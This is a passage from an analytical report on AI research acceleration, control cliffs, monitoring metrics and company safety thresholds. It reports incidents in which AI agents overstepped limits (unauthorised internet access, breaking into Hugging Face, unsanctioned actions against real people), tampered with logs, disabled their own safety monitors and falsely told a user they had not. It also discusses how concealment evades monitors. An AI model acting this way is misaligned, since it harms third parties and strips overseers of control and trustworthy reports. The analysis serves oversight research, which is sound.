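Agents also acted outside their assigned scope during real work and testing. In the best-known case, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead worked together, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

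AISI had its own incident during a routine cybersecurity test with some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organisations. AISI's security team discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, so ordinary network security detected it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that AISI had made the incident public by 6 August.

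On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring while doing routine programming work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both had considered whether they should preserve the safeguards, but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it hadn't weakened them. OpenAI dates one case to 3 October and discovered the other on 6 October. It thinks the agents may have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

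The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring off. Of all the incidents, these come closest to a threshold, because an agent that removes its monitor can reduce detection by that monitor from nearly complete to zero in one step, without any change in its capabilities. But the effect was limited to particular jobs, and OpenAI still found out. It is now trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

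Detection can be fast when the monitors are running. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents covered about 99.9% of their traffic in March 2026 and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. But a review after the session can't prevent damage during it. For Astra, OpenAI added alerts to staff who can stop an agent's work.

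None of these accounts describes agents that people were unable to stop. The incidents therefore don't show a control cliff, which requires a loss that is hard to reverse. They don't clearly show a slope either, because the number of known incidents depends on how many agents companies run, how much access the agents have and how closely people look. All three can change from month to month, so reported cases can rise without oversight getting worse.

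### Are these correctable failures, or only the ones people caught?

On a hopeful reading, oversight worked in these incidents. After several incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It built new tests from the failures it had observed, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this slowed its own research.

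A result from AISI's tests of Astra supports this reading. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. Much of the problem therefore came from ambiguity about what the model was allowed to do, which developers can reduce.

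The pessimistic reading is that people know only about the failures that someone caught and made public. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. This is evidence of incomplete disclosure more than of failed detection, but both make the trend harder for outsiders to judge.

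Mowshowitz thinks learning by trial and error can work if developers use each failure they catch to find and fix an underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch one symptom after another.

The two readings can both be true. Suppose a model would misbehave in 100 cases, and monitors can catch 80 of them. If the developers eliminate 90% of the cases monitors can catch and none of the others, 8 visible cases and 20 hidden ones remain. The model is much safer, with 28 cases instead of 100, but the hidden share has risen from 20% to 71%. Anyone who counts only alarms will think misbehaviour has fallen by 90%.

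Which reading is closer to the truth therefore depends on how much misbehaviour monitors miss, and on whether fixing what they catch also fixes the rest. Developers can estimate detection rates by instructing models to misbehave and counting how often the monitors notice, as OpenAI did with Astra, but this works only for the kinds of misbehaviour they think to try. A model that quietly did poor safety research would leave only disappointing results, so it would be harder to catch than the agents on the wiki, which left thousands of public posts for outsiders to find.

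## How could anyone tell an explosion from fast but steady progress?

World population is one of Thorstad's examples of fast growth that levelled off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in *Science* that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people. The forecast came from fitting a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. On a hyperbola, the population doubles every time the time left before the final date halves. Li and colleagues recall the forecast because the same kind of curve now appears in models of AI progress.

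The table compares the real population with a simple hyperbola that ends on that date and passes through the true figure for 1960.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 |

In 1990, thirty years after the forecast, the population was still within 3% of the hyperbolic curve. But its growth rate had peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and had been falling for two decades. It was now about 1.8%, while the curve required 2.7%. Anyone who watched the growth rate could have rejected the forecast long before the total looked wrong.

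### Why the curves look alike at first

Someone trying to spot an explosion early faces the same problem in reverse. The next table uses Chan and colleagues' values for the growth equation to compare an accelerating curve with a steady exponential. Both start at 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double software quality every 4.5 months if it stayed constant.

| Months | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Difference |
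|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 25% |
| 9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 84% |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 | 315% |

A 25% difference after six months is easy to notice only if the steady rate is known in advance, as it is in the table. An observer who has to estimate that rate from the data can fit a slightly faster exponential to the accelerating curve. If this exponential passes through the curve's first and last points in those six months, it is never more than about 7% away from the curve in between. Few measures of AI progress are accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

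### How many improvements an ideal observer needs

Li and colleagues calculate how soon even a very well-informed observer could tell an explosion from steady progress. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random moments. Under steady progress, the average arrival rate is constant. In an explosion, each improvement makes the next ones arrive faster by raising the natural logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ.

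The observer knows the initial rate, knows what ℓ would be in an explosion, and sees the exact moment of every improvement. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to choose between steady progress and an explosion, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

The power of −2/3 comes from how evidence accumulates. Early waiting times are almost the same under both hypotheses, so they provide very little evidence. By the k-th improvement, the logarithms of the two arrival rates differ by k times ℓ, and the evidence from one waiting time is roughly proportional to the square of that difference. The total evidence from n waiting times is then proportional to ℓ²n³. A reliable decision requires a fixed amount of evidence, so n has to grow as ℓ^(−2/3) when ℓ shrinks. If ℓ is eight times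 smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

The table gives exact results from the same growth equation for improvements of different sizes. The pace in the fourth column follows from ℓ and the number of improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Pace of progress by then (start = 1) | Share of the expected time that remains | Likely time remaining |
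|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 | 60% | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3.0 | 33% | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 | 9% | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | about 90 | 1% | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

If each improvement is a doubling, ℓ is 0.27, because each doubling raises the arrival rate by 31%. The observer needs nine doublings to tell an explosion from steady progress. By then the explosion has already happened. Progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the model has only 9% of the initially expected time left before it reaches infinity.

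If each improvement makes the software 1% better, ℓ is about 0.004 and the observer needs 130 improvements to decide. By then the software is only about 3.6 times as good as at the start, progress is 1.7 times as fast, and 60% of the expected time is left. Small steps give more warning because they provide many observations before the pace has changed much.

Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Li and colleagues point out that the size of an improvement in their model doesn't correspond directly to anything measurable. Laboratories make thousands of small refinements and occasional big advances, such as reasoning models.

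### Why real observers do worse

Li and colleagues made the test as favourable to the observer as they could. If the initial rate is unknown, their calculations suggest, though they haven't proved it, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. That means roughly 207 small improvements instead of 130, with about 45% of the time remaining instead of 60%. If ℓ is also unknown, no fixed number is enough, because for any number of observations, some accelerations are too gentle to detect.

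Real observers also don't know when an acceleration might begin, so they keep checking, and each check could give a false alarm. If the chance of that is 5% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent checks is 46%.

No one can see a clean series of improvements, either. Li and colleagues note that the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 were not 722 separate discoveries, since they formed 372 groups of related results and OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later. They are also cautious about OpenAI's report that its coding agents worked 3.1 days for every human working day in mid-August. That number measures activity, and OpenAI acknowledged that its compute had grown at the same time.

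People outside the companies see even less. In May 2026, Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether the latest Claude models were the start of an acceleration. The evidence that would have settled the question came from newer, unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, adding them later raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

The pace could also rise once and then stay at its new level, a third possibility that the ideal observer never has to consider. Reinforcement learning might have had that effect at Anthropic. METR's estimate compares the slopes of two straight lines, so it describes a change of pace but can't show whether the pace is still rising. Anthropic's scores over the next year should help show this. They should rise by about another 29 points by October 2027 if the change was a single step, or by about 58 if the pace doubles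 again.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Waiting for a reliable answer can leave too little time to act on it. Li and colleagues calculate how early a response must start, again assuming that progress comes in doublings and that the values in the growth equation are known. For a 95% chance of completing a response that takes twelve months to prepare before the model reaches infinity, people must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so a government that needed a year to prepare would have less than a 95% chance of being ready in time even if it began on the first day.

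A three-month response would have to start before the fifth doubling, but the ideal observer needs nine doublings to reach a 5% error rate, so anyone who insists on that rate will act too late. Acting earlier means accepting more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A company can keep older systems and train people to work without AI at fairly low cost, even if no explosion follows. It would need better evidence to justify stopping research for a year.

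Li and colleagues also show why a calendar date is a poor basis for planning. In the doubling case, the remaining time is likely to be between about half and 1.7 times its average, however close the end is, so the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. They therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time.

All these figures come from an equation that leaves out the delays of training and deployment. A delay of a few months makes the acceleration much slower, which leaves more time, but the acceleration also takes longer to show up in the data.

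### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021). He asked whether rapid improvement in computing could eventually speed up growth across the whole economy. The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which also determines whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI research.

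Suppose the price of computing falls by half. If people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it. Computing then becomes a growing part of the economy, and its fast progress raises overall growth. If they buy only 50% more, they spend 25% less on it, and a growing share of their money goes to services like haircuts and nursing, where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this second pattern Baumol's cost disease.

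Nordhaus applied similar reasoning to production. If machines can easily replace workers, the share of national income going to owners of capital should rise towards 100% as machines get cheaper. The stock of capital should grow faster than output, and productivity and wages should accelerate.

Five of his seven tests came out negative, including those for productivity and wages. The other two came out positive because capital's share of income had risen and information technology made up a growing part of all capital. Both trends were so slow that extending them put a singularity about a century away.

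Nordhaus's data come from before the present AI systems, so his results are weak evidence about the 2020s. His tests could also miss an explosion that began inside a few AI companies, because their research is a tiny part of the economy and official statistics arrive months late. But his method has an important advantage over fitting a curve to output, because it tests whether the mechanism for acceleration is present, and that can become visible before growth changes.

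### What AI companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, apply a similar approach inside AI companies. They argue that benchmarks measure what AI can do in tests, but not how far companies have automated their research or what happens as a result. They propose fourteen metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, how many people they employ and what permissions their AI systems have.

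One metric is the capital share of research spending, which resembles Nordhaus's test for the economy. If a laboratory spends $100 million on staff and $300 million on compute, its capital share is 75%. A rise towards 100% would show that machines were taking over the work, but not that the work was accelerating. If AI supplied almost unlimited research labour but compute for experiments was scarce, nearly all the money would go to compute even though research might barely speed up.

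Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want to measure an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen or narrow this gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. But agents also produce more work to check, and staff who no longer write the code may lose the knowledge they need to find its faults. Suppose agents make 1,000 code changes a week and reviewers check 800 properly. If the agents then make 8,000 and reviewers with AI tools check 5,000, the company does about six times as much oversight, but unchecked changes rise from 200 to 3,000.

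No single metric is reliable enough, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend combining them. For example, it would be worrying if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while also finding more faults in AI's work. They also advise companies to compare progress in safety and capability research, since a large speed-up in both would mean something different from a speed-up in capabilities alone.

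The next table covers several of these metrics and some from the research on growth and oversight. Each hypothesis's predictions are inferences from the arguments about explosions and control cliffs. Nobody has been able to check them, because no company has yet seen an explosion or a control cliff.

| Indicator | Steady progress | Capability explosion | Control cliff | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
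| Yearly gain on a capability index | Stays about the same, perhaps after a single step up | Keeps getting larger | No particular pattern | Models outgrow the tests, or one new method raises the pace once |
| Generation time | Roughly constant | Gets shorter, without smaller gains per generation | May not change | A company can release models more often without improving them faster |
| Software progress on a fixed amount of compute | Constant or slowing | Speeds up | No particular pattern | Compute keeps growing, so researchers have to estimate its effect |
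| How much successive models can improve the same starting system | Changes little | Rises from model to model | No particular pattern | The test may be easier than real research |
| Capital share of research spending | Stable or rising slowly | Rises towards 100% | May rise as people who could work without AI leave | Also rises if a shortage of compute is slowing research |
| Permissions and high-stakes decisions given to AI | Rise slowly | Probably rise fast | Rise while tests of oversight still look good | People may formally approve decisions they haven't examined |
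| Share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | Stable or falling slowly | May fall fast in months, but gradually per generation | Holds steady, then drops between two generations | Covers only the kinds of sabotage that testers think of |
| Known cases of AI evading control | Follow the amount of AI use | Rise as agents multiply | May stay rare until the drop | A fall can mean better behaviour or better hiding |
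| Time needed to return to a trusted system or work without AI | Short and stable | Stays short if the company keeps old systems and trained staff | Gets longer before the drop | A drill may leave out the systems that are hardest to replace |

The first three rows are the most useful combination for detecting an explosion. Extra compute could explain a faster rise in test scores, and a change in release schedules could explain shorter generations. Even together, those explanations would not be enough if scores rose faster and faster, generations got shorter, and software progress on fixed compute also sped up. Repeating the fourth test with each new model would then help show whether the models themselves were getting better at producing improvements.

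### Can anyone see a control cliff coming?

A control cliff is harder to anticipate because the results before it show no downward trend to extrapolate. Relying on a single pass-or-fail test makes it even harder.

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale tracks how far misbehaviour has spread and whether people can still correct it, so it suits a gradual loss of control. The scale counts concealment only if someone discovers it, so an AI that waited to act until it could win might keep the warning level low until shortly before people lost control.

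Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety argument that models' relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The best warning signs of a sudden loss of control are therefore the conditions that would make it possible. A company can count how many decisions its AI systems make without human approval, how many of its monitors are copies of the same model, and how long its staff would need to restore a system they trust. These numbers can get worse while every measure of the AI's behaviour looks excellent. Companies can't use them to predict whether or when control would fail, but they can use them to see how much people would lose if it did. They can also collect them without having to detect deception by the model.

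### What counts as dramatic acceleration?

Anthropic already has a formal threshold for the acceleration of AI research. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic separated two levels of automation: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that can dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, keeps dramatic acceleration as a threshold. According to Cotra, it has two conditions:

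- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, instead of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The words "or expects" matter because measurements of a sustained rate lag behind events. On the accelerating curve from the earlier comparison, which reaches infinity after 16.65 months, the pace doubles after about 8.3 months. But if progress had been steady before the start, the average pace over the previous twelve months would not reach double the old rate until almost 13 months. A company that waited for that average to double would recognise the acceleration only when the current pace was about 4.5 times the original and less than four months remained.

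A doubled pace of progress doesn't prove that an explosion is under way, because the pace could double once and then stop rising. The threshold works best as an early alarm. It will produce some false positives, but it gives people more time to respond.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa writes that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

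METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with the company that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still small.

Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. At the start of the month, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that the findings meant Anthropic had already met it. A document about Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November stated that the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

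Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how the last two statements can both be true. The first is about one model. The second is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Cotra has the better case based on the policy's wording, which requires only that Anthropic expect a doubled pace and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's findings easily support the second condition, even if reinforcement learning gets much of the credit.

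It is much less certain that the pace of progress has already doubled. METR's main estimate of the ratio between the new and old pace is slightly below 2. If the errors in that estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is a little over a third. This doesn't account for other ways of analysing the scores.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. The policy compares the present rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average over a period that included a slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI's help was 18 points a year instead of 15, the recent rate of 29 points a year would be 1.6 times as fast.

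Part of the disagreement also comes from using two different baselines. The policy compares the speed of progress with its past speed, while Anthropic's public statement in August compared the speed of research with what it would have been without AI. On METR's rough figures, the first ratio is about 2 and the second about 1.7. A company's progress could therefore pass double the historical rate while the company truthfully reports that AI hasn't doubled its research speed.

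### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Other companies set different thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it helps produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

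The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat acceleration and automation as separate levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

| Company | What the speed test requires | What else can trigger an alarm | Main weakness |
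|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI's help | Expecting that pace, without having observed it | People can disagree about the baseline and the cause |
| OpenAI (April 2025), "Critical" | A new generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | A superhuman research scientist | The speed test reacts late |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Full automation of any AI research team | "Substantially" leaves a lot to judgement |

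OpenAI's speed test would be met very late in an explosion without delays. On the same accelerating curve, progress becomes five times as fast after 13.3 months. If it had to stay that fast for three months, the test would be met about ten days before the equation reached infinity. Real delays would leave more time than that, and OpenAI's test for a superhuman researcher might be met first. The three-month requirement stops a lucky month from setting off the company's highest alarm. Anthropic's lower threshold gives earlier warning but is easier to meet with a temporary gain. A company could use both, with modest precautions when progress is twice as fast and much stricter ones when it is five times as fast.

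### Who gets to see the numbers

These indicators don't help people outside a company if the company keeps them secret. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports but also allows redactions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them and said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

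That is a serious argument, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could help cause the acceleration the report is meant to warn about. It is a weaker argument against telling a government in confidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with four metrics: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, cases of AI subverting control, the distribution of compute, and the capital share of research spending. Independent researchers could meanwhile estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

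Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide an acceleration at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%. But totals could also reveal an acceleration across several companies that none of them would see in its own figures. A government would therefore need both the totals and the separate figures, even if it published only the totals.

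In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing information that it did not have to disclose. Outsiders depend heavily on such voluntary disclosure, and a company under more commercial pressure might reveal less. Mowshowitz wants the American Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and the company's other evidence.

Reports would also have to come often enough. If a company takes a year to produce each new generation of models, an annual report can cover every generation. If that time falls to six weeks, eight generations pass between reports. If companies reported their generation times, as Ord proposes, it would help governments notice this change. Governments could then ask for a report on each new generation before the company uses it for research.
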